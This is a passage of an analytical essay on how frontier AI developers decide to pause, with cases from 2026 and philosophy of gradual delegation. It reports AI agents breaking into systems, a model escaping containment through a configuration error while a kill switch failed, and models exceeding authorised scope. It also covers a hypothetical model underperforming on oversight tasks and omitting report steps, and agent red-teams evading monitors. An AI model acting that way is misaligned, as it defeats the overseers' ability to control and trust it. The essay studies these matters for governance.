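| Income from customers | Yes | Sales, and customers who don't come back |
| A stock-market listing | Rarely | Some of its share price, but it owes shareholders no repayment |
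| Rivalry | Not alone | Its place among the leaders, unless the others stop too |

The cost of a pause depends mostly on what the developer stops. For example, a developer that rented $2 billion of computing a month and used 40% of it to train new models would waste $2.4 billion if it paused all training for three months and left those machines idle. If it could move three quarters of them to serving customers or to safety research, it would waste $600 million. If it also withdrew its best existing model from sale, it would lose revenue and have fewer customers for the spare machines to serve.

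AI data centres are easier to reuse than the Shoreham nuclear plant was. A reactor can do very little except generate power, and nobody could agree on another use for the site. Planners considered a gas-fired plant and a ferry terminal, but neither went ahead. A data centre full of AI chips can run existing models as easily as it can train new ones. But if every developer stopped at once, the chips' resale value would collapse, since all the developers would be trying to rent out the same machines.

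Computing capacity is scarce, which gives developers an ordinary reason to reserve it years ahead. Their contracts can have the effect the nuclear executive wanted even if they don't share his motives. How strong the effect is depends on cancellation terms, which companies mostly keep private.

A listing should reveal some of these terms, because a company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its major obligations and risks. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in late 2026, on the day one of Zvi's weekly posts came out. The common description of listing as a point of no return for a company's caution seems exaggerated, because shareholders can't demand their money back if Anthropic stops a training run, as lenders could if it missed a payment. LILCO paid no dividends for five years but still had to pay interest. Money from selling shares could help a company survive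 a long pause.

The pressure from a listing is less direct. A falling share price would immediately and publicly show the directors what a pause cost, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster would have no price. Staff who own shares would also lose money, and shareholders could vote for different directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit, so the law wouldn't force them to put the share price first. It is harder to know whether they would risk their jobs to put the public interest first.

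Rivalry is probably the largest cost of stopping, though it isn't written into any contract. According to Zvi, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by three points on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and Astra led Google's Gemini 4 Neon by one. With models this close, customers can switch easily when one company withdraws its product. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead, and three points may not be enough. Rivalry is also the only cost in the table that other companies can remove, by stopping at the same time.

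Zvi suggests asking whether you would ideally want a pause before asking how to carry one out. This is a good way to keep exit costs from distorting the judgement of risk. Directors who start by considering their contracts may talk themselves into believing the model is safe because stopping would be too expensive.

### When developers paid to stop

Some developers have paused or abandoned AI work despite the expense and their commitments. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, although it had computing to pay for and its competitors kept going. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol later that year. Uber's sale of its self-driving unit shows that a company can leave a whole line of AI work after investing heavily in it, especially if it can find a buyer.

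These cases don't establish how a developer would behave if stopping threatened its survival. OpenAI's pause was limited in scope, and the company could expect to make up the lost time. Uber had another source of revenue. A company that earns nearly all its money from its models, and whose competitors are weeks behind, would lose much more from an open-ended halt to training and sales.

Whether a company pauses training for a short time seems to depend more on later decisions than on earlier commitments. The company can put its machines to other uses and keep its customers, so directors who want to stop usually can. Earlier commitments probably matter more for a halt of several years, because every month the company's debts and lost income would grow and it would fall further behind its competitors. Most of those costs come from how fast the business grew, and few people would have thought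 of growth as a choice about whether they could later stop.

Commitments make stopping expensive, but people still decide whether to stop and who pays for it. At Shoreham, the state could spread $4.2 billion over 40 years of electricity bills because Long Islanders had no other power company. An AI developer's customers could leave for a competitor as soon as it raised prices to pay for a halt, so the money would have to come from its shareholders, its suppliers or taxpayers.

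## How a frontier developer decides whether to pause

News reports usually describe a pause as if the company were one person, as in "OpenAI decided to stop training". The political scientist Graham Allison showed in *Essence of Decision* (1971) how much this leaves out. He explained the American blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis of October 1962 in three different ways, each of which accounted for facts that the others did not.

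In the rational-actor model, a government has goals, lists its options, estimates what each would lead to and picks the best. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers considered doing nothing, diplomacy, an air strike and an invasion. They chose a blockade because it showed resolve without killing anyone and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

In the organisational-routine model, a government consists of large organisations that mostly follow their existing procedures. Leaders can choose among these procedures but can rarely invent a new one in a week. Allison used this to explain why air force planners wouldn't promise that a strike would destroy every missile. They had classified the missiles as mobile, so they assumed that some might have moved, although moving one took about six days.

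In the bargaining model, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, information and allies, and may be one that none of them would have chosen alone. During the Cuban missile crisis, the military chiefs wanted an air strike, while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued for a blockade. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that a president picks most of these advisers and can overrule them, so the model can excuse the president from responsibility. His objection applies well to AI companies, where the chief executive often chose the senior staff who might argue for a pause.

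Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed a fourth explanation, the garbage can model, in 1972. They had universities in mind, where people disagree about what they want, don't fully understand how the university gets its results, and take part in decisions only now and then. In the model, problems, solutions, people and opportunities to decide arise separately, and the result depends largely on which of them happen to coincide. A scheduled meeting is the garbage can, into which people throw whatever problems and favourite solutions they have.

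Cohen, March and Olsen turned this into a computer simulation. Each problem attached to a choice demands some energy, and each participant supplies some. The organisation makes the choice once the supply at least equals the demand. Sometimes people supply enough to solve the problems. But they may also choose before any problem has become attached, or the problems may move to another choice and leave an easy decision that solves nothing. Solving the problems was not the most common way of reaching a decision. Later political scientists have argued that the simulation doesn't match the verbal theory very well, so it is more useful for raising questions than for making forecasts.

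### One ambiguous warning, explained four ways

Suppose that in April a developer finds that its best model, which 3,000 employees use, does worse on tasks about its own oversight than on equally hard tasks about other things, and sometimes leaves steps out of its reports. The model could be hiding its abilities, or the tasks could be badly written. The head of safety thinks there is a 20% chance that it is misaligned, and the head of research says 3%. The next big training run starts in two weeks, and a product launch is five weeks away.

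A rational developer would compare the expected costs of continuing and stopping. Suppose that continuing with a misaligned model would cost the company $40 billion on average, that a 30-day stop would cost $1.5 billion, and that investigators would find and fix the problem during the stop three times out of four. If the chance of misalignment is 10%, continuing has an expected cost of $4 billion. Stopping has an expected cost of $2.5 billion, which is $1.5 billion for the stop plus $1 billion for the cases the investigators miss. The company should therefore stop, as it should whenever the chance of misalignment is above 5%.

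This model predicts that the company will pause soon after its estimate passes 5%, stopping every use through which the AI could do serious harm and continuing the others. It also predicts that the company will announce the real reason and make resuming depend on evidence. But these predictions require a single estimate, and this company has two, one of 20%, which calls for a pause, and one of 3%, which does not.

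The routine model predicts that nothing happens in April, because the company's safety framework has thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research but none for a model that hides things. Real frameworks often have this gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve in December 2025, and only those of Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver named misalignment or loss of control among the risks they covered. Under the routine model, no one acts on the warning until the launch review in May. If the reviewers then decide to act, they use existing controls, perhaps cutting off the model's internet access, whether or not that addresses the danger. The pause lasts 14 days because the last one did, and the announcement reuses the wording of the previous one. Work resumes when staff have completed a checklist.

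When a developer decides by bargaining, the result is a compromise between people who want different things. For example, the head of safety might want to stop all internal use, while the head of research needs the training run and the head of sales needs the launch. The lawyers want to keep the word "misaligned" out of written records, and the chief executive wants to avoid resignations. They agree to postpone the training run by two weeks, keep using the model with more monitoring, and keep the launch date. They probably agree just before the run is due to start, or just after someone threatens to go to the press, because the safety team has the most leverage then. The announcement mentions "additional precautions", a phrase they can all accept. *AI 2027* describes a chief executive making this kind of compromise.

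In the garbage can model, a decision depends heavily on timing. For example, a meeting about a launch might have to deal with three problems: possible misalignment, which would take nine hours of senior people's attention, an overspent computing budget, which would take four, and a quarrel about who runs the new office, which would take three. The people at the meeting have only ten hours between them, so they can't settle anything. Then someone suggests handing misalignment to a working group. The other two problems need only seven hours, so the launch is approved that afternoon.

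The same process could also produce a pause. The security team has wanted for a year to rebuild the company's test environments, and the warning gives it a chance to do so. The company stops for three weeks to rebuild them, though this does little to help anyone find out whether the model is lying. The company then announces the rebuilding as its response to the warning.

People at AI developers, like those in Cohen, March and Olsen's universities, can't easily show that a proposed solution fits the problem, because nobody has a proven method for establishing that a model is aligned. But a company with a strong chief executive and a launch date has far less room to drift than a faculty senate.

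### Who has the formal power to stop

Most frontier developers have written down conditions for stopping. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, eight had conditions for halting development, nine for halting deployment, and six for both. Under Meta's framework, one of the plainest, the company would stop developing a model that reached the critical risk threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk.

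Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A Critical finding therefore gives staff grounds to stop work on an unreleased model.

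Until Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether safeguards were good enough to proceed, and shared their decision with the board. The new policy also relies on the judgement of the company's leaders. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders think both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

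The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to determine. At all these companies, the people with the clearest power to order a long pause are also responsible for revenue.

Some lower-ranking staff can order a short pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a new monitoring system that raises its highest alert when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

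This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as Thiokol's engineers needed on the night before the Challenger launch. Doubt is enough to stop. The rule is also set before anyone knows which project a pause would delay, which makes bargaining harder. However, it covers only the activity that the system has flagged, so it could end a dangerous run but couldn't settle whether the company should be training such models.

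Governments can also stop a developer. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported in June that agencies in the department that imposed the freeze had tested Anthropic's Fable model and approved it for launch only days before its release. Anthropic disputed the freeze, arguing that competitors' systems had the same capability. If the government acted as a single rational actor, it must have learned something important in those few days. It may have, but a disagreement between two groups of officials who wanted different things explains the freeze at least as well.

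### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Developers build a model in stages, and the pauses of 2026 affected different stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, developers reward the model for doing tasks well. The model can often run code and use tools during this stage, so it can do real damage before its release.

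On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had restricted a model designed to work on long tasks. The restriction applied to one model, whereas most of the stops and delays in the table covered a whole kind of work.

| Decider (2026) | Trigger | Scope | Length | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The Hugging Face break-in | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | Varied, with many workloads still paused on 18 August | Workloads that staff had cleared | Each workload meets new security controls |
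| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The break-in, and signs that the Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training and tests | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and tests | New safety and security requirements in place |
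| OpenAI, September | A research model gained internet access on 20 September | Training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Security tests by AI agents | Repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Public release of that model | Open-ended | Work on later models | None, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead |
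| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents reported in late July | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Other training | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, by its own account | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects and sales of existing models | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | It finishes training a model that advances the frontier | Using that model to make later ones more capable | 14 days | Safety and security research with the model | The 14 days are over |

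The table can name only a company as the decider in each case. In its August account, OpenAI writes "we" throughout and doesn't mention who proposed the pause or whether anyone objected. Companies nearly always describe their decisions as a rational actor would, so the public record will tend to support the rational-actor model even when the decision came from an argument or an accident.

### How OpenAI stopped and restarted

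Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. The restart was therefore a series of technical approvals, with no single date for the return to normal.

The next step began with a test, after which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company had concluded "last night" that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The evidence was uncertain, but the framework already set out what a Critical model required. This is close to a pure routine, and it worked as a tripwire should, because the company had to act on an ambiguous result under a rule written when nobody had anything to lose by it.

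The routine doesn't explain everything that followed. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework, and it held back its largest training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It estimates that the new monitoring adds computing equal to about 20% of the inference (the running of models) that it monitors. These choices look like those of a rational actor responding to a danger, because the stop covered the work in which models could do the most damage and let smaller runs continue in order to produce evidence.

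The terms of the two-week pause also look like a compromise between the safety and product teams. The pause covered only the latest models "intended for deployment", and some other work went on. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run once the new requirements were in place, but it kept holding back some smaller experimental runs. Six days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called its first model to reach the Critical level. The safety teams got time and new controls, and the product teams got their launch. But a single careful person might have chosen the same terms, since the large run was for future versions of Astra and the company could release the current one without it, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which explanation is right.

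The September pause came closest to a clear decision. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. The harm was far smaller than in July but the pause was wider, which makes sense if OpenAI was reacting to what the escape revealed about its new safeguards rather than to the damage.

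OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments to find the remaining weaknesses. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and concluded that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October. This condition for resuming was reasonable, but much weaker than requiring that agents have no route to the internet at all.

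Nobody outside OpenAI decided whether it had met the condition. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks afterwards. The day before, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

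OpenAI also proposed a stricter procedure on 28 September, during the pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI said it was still building towards full safety cases, and it restarted three days later. If OpenAI turns the guidelines into a binding rule, it may have a procedure for the next ambiguous warning that it lacked in September.

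OpenAI made a simpler choice about one product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release after internal tests. By 19 November, according to Zvi's post that day, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were out. OpenAI therefore gave up weeks of sales from a new model, but its customers always had a flagship to use. Shelving a model would be much harder for a company with no successor on the way.

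### What Anthropic's delay changed

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic revealed the pauses only around the start of September, so outsiders couldn't have observed the decision when it was made.

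The delay it announced on 30 November is harder to classify, because nothing in particular had gone wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the general case for slowing down in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that risk prevention needed time to keep up with capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers should slow down enough to proceed safely.

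Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes Amodei's promise to extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by then. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another during testing. It had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that they came from the teams that advance the frontier. That transfer could matter more than the delay itself. In the bargaining model, people get their way partly through the staff and budget they control, and the transfer shifts both towards safety.

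The training delay itself seems to slow progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. In the same model, the 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. These figures come from one uncertain model by people who want a much longer pause, but it is plausible that delaying a visible milestone by six weeks slows progress by less than six weeks when most of the work leading up to it continues.

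The timing also suggests that the company decided before 30 November. Anthropic had filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that the filing already mentioned a recent choice to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". The reason given there was to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft. The November essay added alignment as a second reason and presented the delay alongside proposals for legislation.

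Under the garbage can model, this would be a solution that became attached to new problems over time. A more ordinary explanation is that a prospectus is meant to warn investors about costs and an essay is meant to persuade legislators, so each would stress different reasons. Either way, the date news reports gave for the decision is the date it was announced.

Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, so nobody can check the delay. That is mostly right, but the commentary concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is a good reason to believe Anthropic delayed something. Its comparison with an earlier delay is a stronger criticism. By Amodei's account, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of its lead of several months. That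 delay was longer than the six-week one that made headlines, and apparently set Anthropic back more.

The 14-day waiting period is the clearest attempt to make pausing routine. It starts when a model finishes training and gives researchers time to study the model before it helps build its successor. Nobody has to argue for the delay each time. The weak point is the exemption for safety and security research. Someone has to classify each project, many projects could count as either safety or capabilities work, and a team that wants to start early has an incentive to call its experiment safety research. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

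### What each view can claim

None of these cases was purely a decision, a compromise or a routine. The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra were mostly decisions, because each time a company had a clear choice and took the more expensive option. OpenAI's August package and Anthropic's November delay look like partial compromises, but that is inferred from the form they took, without minutes or testimony to confirm it. The restart of OpenAI's July workloads, the 30-minute rule and the waiting period are routines.

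People who think control over AI depends on a few decisions can point to more evidence in 2026 than they could a year earlier. On identifiable occasions, two companies stopped work they wanted to do, and the machines stopped. In September, OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage, according to a company statement reported by Business Standard. If the leaders had been more reckless, some of these pauses wouldn't have happened. They also decided when each pause ended, which makes their judgement matter even more.

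But the cases don't include the kind of choice this view is about. Every stop was short, narrow, or both, and none would have forced the company to abandon its plans for more capable models. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice this and then stop. Unlike the Critical threshold, the promise has no test. This matters because, in the invented company with the 20% and 3% estimates, each executive could sincerely promise to stop when the evidence was strong enough.

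The best evidence for the drift view is the repairs OpenAI made during its pauses. In its August account, OpenAI expected its models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". In September, AI agents tested whether other AI agents could escape. This was probably the best method available, since it found flaws that people had missed. But each pause ended with the company relying more on AI to supervise AI, and it adopted this as an engineering fix. A committee deciding whether to resume training would have seen the added AI supervision as a reason for confidence.

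Failures led to tighter limits, as the view that AI is a normal technology predicts. The escape in September, after a month of improvements, is some evidence against that view. Small choices about access and configuration had left weaknesses that the August safeguards missed, and OpenAI found many of them only after it had stopped and searched for them.

Outsiders may eventually be able to check parts of a developer's decision about pausing, because OpenAI has joined Anthropic in agreeing to host embedded evaluators, who are independent but have roughly the same access as employees. They could see who asked for a pause, who resisted, and what the company knew when it restarted. Zvi reports that the access so far falls short of what the companies promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

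## Whether a line can be drawn in a series of small delegations

OpenAI came out of its 2026 pauses relying a little more on AI to supervise AI, and it would be hard to say which increase in that reliance was too much. Philosophers have puzzled over series like this since the fourth century BC, when Eubulides supposedly asked how many grains of wheat make a heap. One grain doesn't make a heap, and adding a second or a third won't change that. Anyone who accepts this for each added grain will end up denying that a million grains make a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap.

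The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites puzzle. The cases must be ordered along a scale, neighbouring cases must differ very little, and a description must be true of the first case and false of the last.

Suppose an executive lets an AI assistant read her calendar. Later she lets it suggest meeting times, accept invitations and answer routine emails. She allows it to spend £10 without asking, then £20, and so on up to £5,000. Then she lets it propose changes to its own instructions for her to approve, and finally she lets it approve those changes itself. She is plainly in control at first and plainly not at the end, when the assistant could undo any limit she set, but each new permission seems too small to make the difference.

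The same reasoning also works backwards. If a user starts with an assistant that approves its own changes and takes away one small permission at a time, she never seems to regain control, even when the assistant can only read her calendar. So the reasoning can't show that a series of small steps is safe or that the first step already gives up control.

Philosophers disagree about where the heap argument goes wrong. On the epistemic view, one particular grain turns the wheat into a heap, but nobody can find out which. On a rival view, supervaluationism, the meaning of "heap" leaves the boundary open. Every reasonable way of making the word exact puts the boundary somewhere, but different ways put it in different places. On both views, some step makes a difference, but examining the steps one by one won't reveal which. So being unable to identify the permission that ended the executive's control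 is not evidence that she still has it.

The puzzle applies to only part of her series. A £500 limit hardly differs from a £510 limit, but proposing a change is a different kind of act from approving it, so she could draw a line between proposing and approving without being arbitrary.

### Small risks that add up

Repeated small risks pose a separate problem that involves no vagueness. Suppose a company grants 50 permissions, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious failure. The chance that none does is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 39%. If the company will accept a total risk of at most 10%, the exact limit is ten such permissions.

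If the 1% is a yearly risk and the company keeps all 50 permissions for five years, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 92%, assuming the failures are independent. If they all came from one flaw in the model, that chance could stay close to 1%, but all 50 permissions might fail together.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, use smoking to separate the two problems. Each cigarette might damage the lungs a little, with no single one enough to cause cancer. Or each might have a small, independent chance of causing a harmful mutation. In the second case, every cigarette offers the same pleasure at the same risk, so the standard theory of rational choice seems to allow only two policies, smoking every time or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible because someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems reasonable.

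The standard theory does better when failure would be a permanent disaster. Suppose a permission saves a company £20,000 but has a 1% chance of causing £1 billion of damage. The average cost is £10 million, so granting it even once is a mistake. Many steps that look harmless might be like this, in which case the company could refuse the first one without a theory about the whole series.

### The self-torturer

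Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) presents a problem about choice, in which someone wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), the device has 1,001 settings, and she can't feel the difference between neighbouring ones, though the high settings are excruciating. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's version, she gets $100,000 each time she turns the dial up, and she can never turn it down. Each time, she should apparently take the money, since she won't feel any worse. But if she keeps going, she ends up rich and in unbearable pain, and would gladly give back all the money to return to the start.

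Quinn thought most people are like the self-torturer in some way. In a passage that Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes, he mentions people who care about their appearance but enjoy one more bite, and pleasant idle moments that add up to a wasted life.

An obvious reply is that if 1,000 steps together do more harm than good, at least one of them must do so too. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest a way to detect the difference between neighboring steps. Someone paid to accept slightly more pain at each setting of a device could try the settings many times in random order and describe the pain. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. She should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the money will no longer be worth the extra pain.

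Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the example of Barry, whose bad back already hurts as much as one of the middle settings. Scientists offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows they won't repeat the offer. He should surely accept, but he would have to refuse if moving up one setting from there were bad in itself. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a series of choices can be irrational even though no choice in it is.

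They compare this with writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article won't stop an author from finishing, but an author who always reads one more will never write the book. They call this a vague project because it requires enough work overall, but not at any particular moment. The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and living without much pain, and she is rational if she stops at a point where she achieves both acceptably.

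Keeping control of an AI system also looks like a vague project. If so, the executive can refuse to raise the assistant's limit from £500 to £510 without proving that the extra £10 is dangerous.

Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that this account fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds the account incomplete, along with the rival view that she should make a plan and keep to it. Philosophers disagree about why she should stop before the end, but hardly anyone doubts that she should.

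### When one step makes the next more likely

The self-torturer gets the same offer every time, whatever she chose before, but in a company, granting one permission can change how people decide about the next. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* explains that a slippery-slope argument claims only that one step makes another more likely. Such an argument can therefore apply even when the steps are easy to tell apart.

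Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, gives a useful test. Whether someone *can* draw a line between the first step and the feared one matters less than whether other people are *likely* to draw it there. His best example is a city that considers putting cameras on its street lamps:

- 20% of voters want no cameras.
- 20% want cameras, but only without face recognition or permanent recordings.
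- 60% want cameras with both.

Now suppose that 30% of each of the last two groups would vote no because cameras cost too much. A plan that included face recognition from the start would get 42% and fail, while plain cameras would get 56% and pass. A few years later the city has already paid for the cameras, so the objection about cost disappears and face recognition passes with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but the middle group's votes for plain cameras have helped bring about the result that group most opposed.

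The slide isn't inevitable. If 30% wanted no cameras, 40% wanted plain ones and 30% wanted face recognition, and cost didn't matter, the middle group could vote with one side to install cameras and with the other to keep face recognition out. So a slippery-slope argument is good when someone can name the mechanism and show that it would move enough of the people who decide. Several of Volokh's mechanisms fit AI delegation well:

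| Mechanism | What it would look like | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Once an assistant can read the inbox, letting it reply takes one changed setting | Strongly |
| Tolerance of small changes | Nobody calls a meeting about another £10 | Strongly |
| Misjudged results | Managers see the hours saved but not the skills lost | Strongly, especially when failures are rare |
| Changed attitudes | New staff assume that someone checked the existing permissions | Mostly where staff can't judge the system themselves |
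| Shifted coalitions | The staff who would object leave, and people who like the system replace them | Slowly |
| Equal treatment | A court rules that if one thing is allowed, a similar thing must be too | Weakly, since companies can usually treat similar tasks differently |

A coalition can lose its majority without anyone changing their mind. Imagine a software company with 60 reviewers and 40 people who run agents. If 80% of the reviewers and 20% of the others want to keep human review, 56 of the 100 support it. As reviewers leave, the company replaces them with people who run agents, until there are 40 reviewers and 60 operators. If the share of supporters in each group stays the same, support falls to 44. A vote to drop review that would have failed before the change would now pass.

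People can also abandon a middle position because it is tiresome to maintain. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* mentions the effort of making and reviewing decisions under a complicated rule. Requiring a person to approve every action is such a rule, and Anthropic dropped it as Claude Code's default after users had approved nearly every prompt.

A first step can also make the next less likely, as when an early failure frightens people. Volokh's percentages are invented, and he says the subject needs research that is hard to do. No one has measured how often one AI permission leads to the next, so the table shows only which mechanisms to look for.

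### Drawing the line in advance

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks the self-torturer should choose a stopping point before she starts, such as setting 25, and keep to it. When she gets there she will want to go one setting further, but she should ask what would happen if she dropped her plan. He thinks she could reasonably expect to slide all the way to setting 1,000 and regret it. Duncan MacIntosh proposes choosing a stopping point at random within a region that is clearly safe.

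The exact stopping point is arbitrary, but that isn't a flaw. Stopping at setting 25 is about as good as stopping at setting 26, and either is far better than never stopping. We can justify having a line by comparing whole policies, without showing that setting 26 is special.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that if she goes on to 26 and stops there, she has more money and feels no worse, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. A rational person could decide to stop later without a plan, just as people who browse the web at work usually stop in time to finish an important memo. This is a good objection for one person who fully controls the dial and feels the pain growing. A company is in a worse position because the people who chose the line may have left, competitors may be pressing it to continue, and losing control may not hurt until it is too late. The mechanisms in the table also push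 a company's decisions along, while the self-torturer faces no such pressure. Bratman's prediction is therefore more convincing for a company than for the person he had in mind.

A firm line can make people more willing to delegate. Volokh points out that voters who fear a total ban on guns may accept a modest restriction if a constitutional right rules out the ban. Doctors might similarly let an AI system draft prescriptions if it had no way to issue them. He also suggests making the feared step expensive, for example by buying cameras that don't work with face recognition. For the executive's assistant, that could mean a payment card whose limit only the bank can change.

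Arbitrary lines can be hard to maintain, though. Volokh argues that when a court allows an exception with an arbitrary limit, later judges may find the exception persuasive and the limit unconvincing. If a company writes that its assistant may spend £500 because it is reliable, the next manager may agree that it is reliable and see no reason for the limit. The company would do better to record that it needs a limit somewhere and chose £500 as a convenient number in the safe range.

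Putting the line in slightly the wrong place does little harm, but putting it far outside the sensible range can do a lot. Suppose the assistant makes 400 purchases a month. If the limit is so low that a person has to approve 390 of them at five minutes each, that takes over 32 hours, and the approver will probably stop reading them carefully. If the limit is £50,000 and the company has £200,000 in the bank, four bad purchases could empty the account, and having a limit might make everyone feel safer than they are. Even a sensible limit needs a cap on total spending, because the assistant could split a £2,000 order into five purchases of £400.

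A line also has to be movable, since the first guess may be poor and the system may improve. Raising the limit to £600 at a scheduled review, after checking a sample of the assistant's purchases, is a new decision, whereas raising it on a Friday afternoon because an urgent order came to £540 is the gradual drift the line was meant to prevent. Developers' tripwires are similar lines for larger dangers.

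The best place for a line that isn't arbitrary is between letting the assistant propose changes to its limits and letting it approve them. Until it can approve changes, someone else can enforce every other limit. Afterwards, it can change them all, including the limit on its own spending. But people can cross even this line gradually. If an executive approves every change without reading it, the assistant is in effect approving its own changes. If she reads nine in ten, she is probably still in charge. She has to set a minimum somewhere between the two, perhaps 80%, but the exact figure will be arbitrary.

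## Whether AI policy changes by small steps or sudden jumps

If companies can't keep to their own limits on AI, governments could set limits for them. Whether governments would act in time depends partly on how policy usually changes. Political scientists have two main theories: incrementalism, in which policy changes through small adjustments to what already exists, and punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of little change are interrupted by occasional bursts of rapid change.

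### Muddling through

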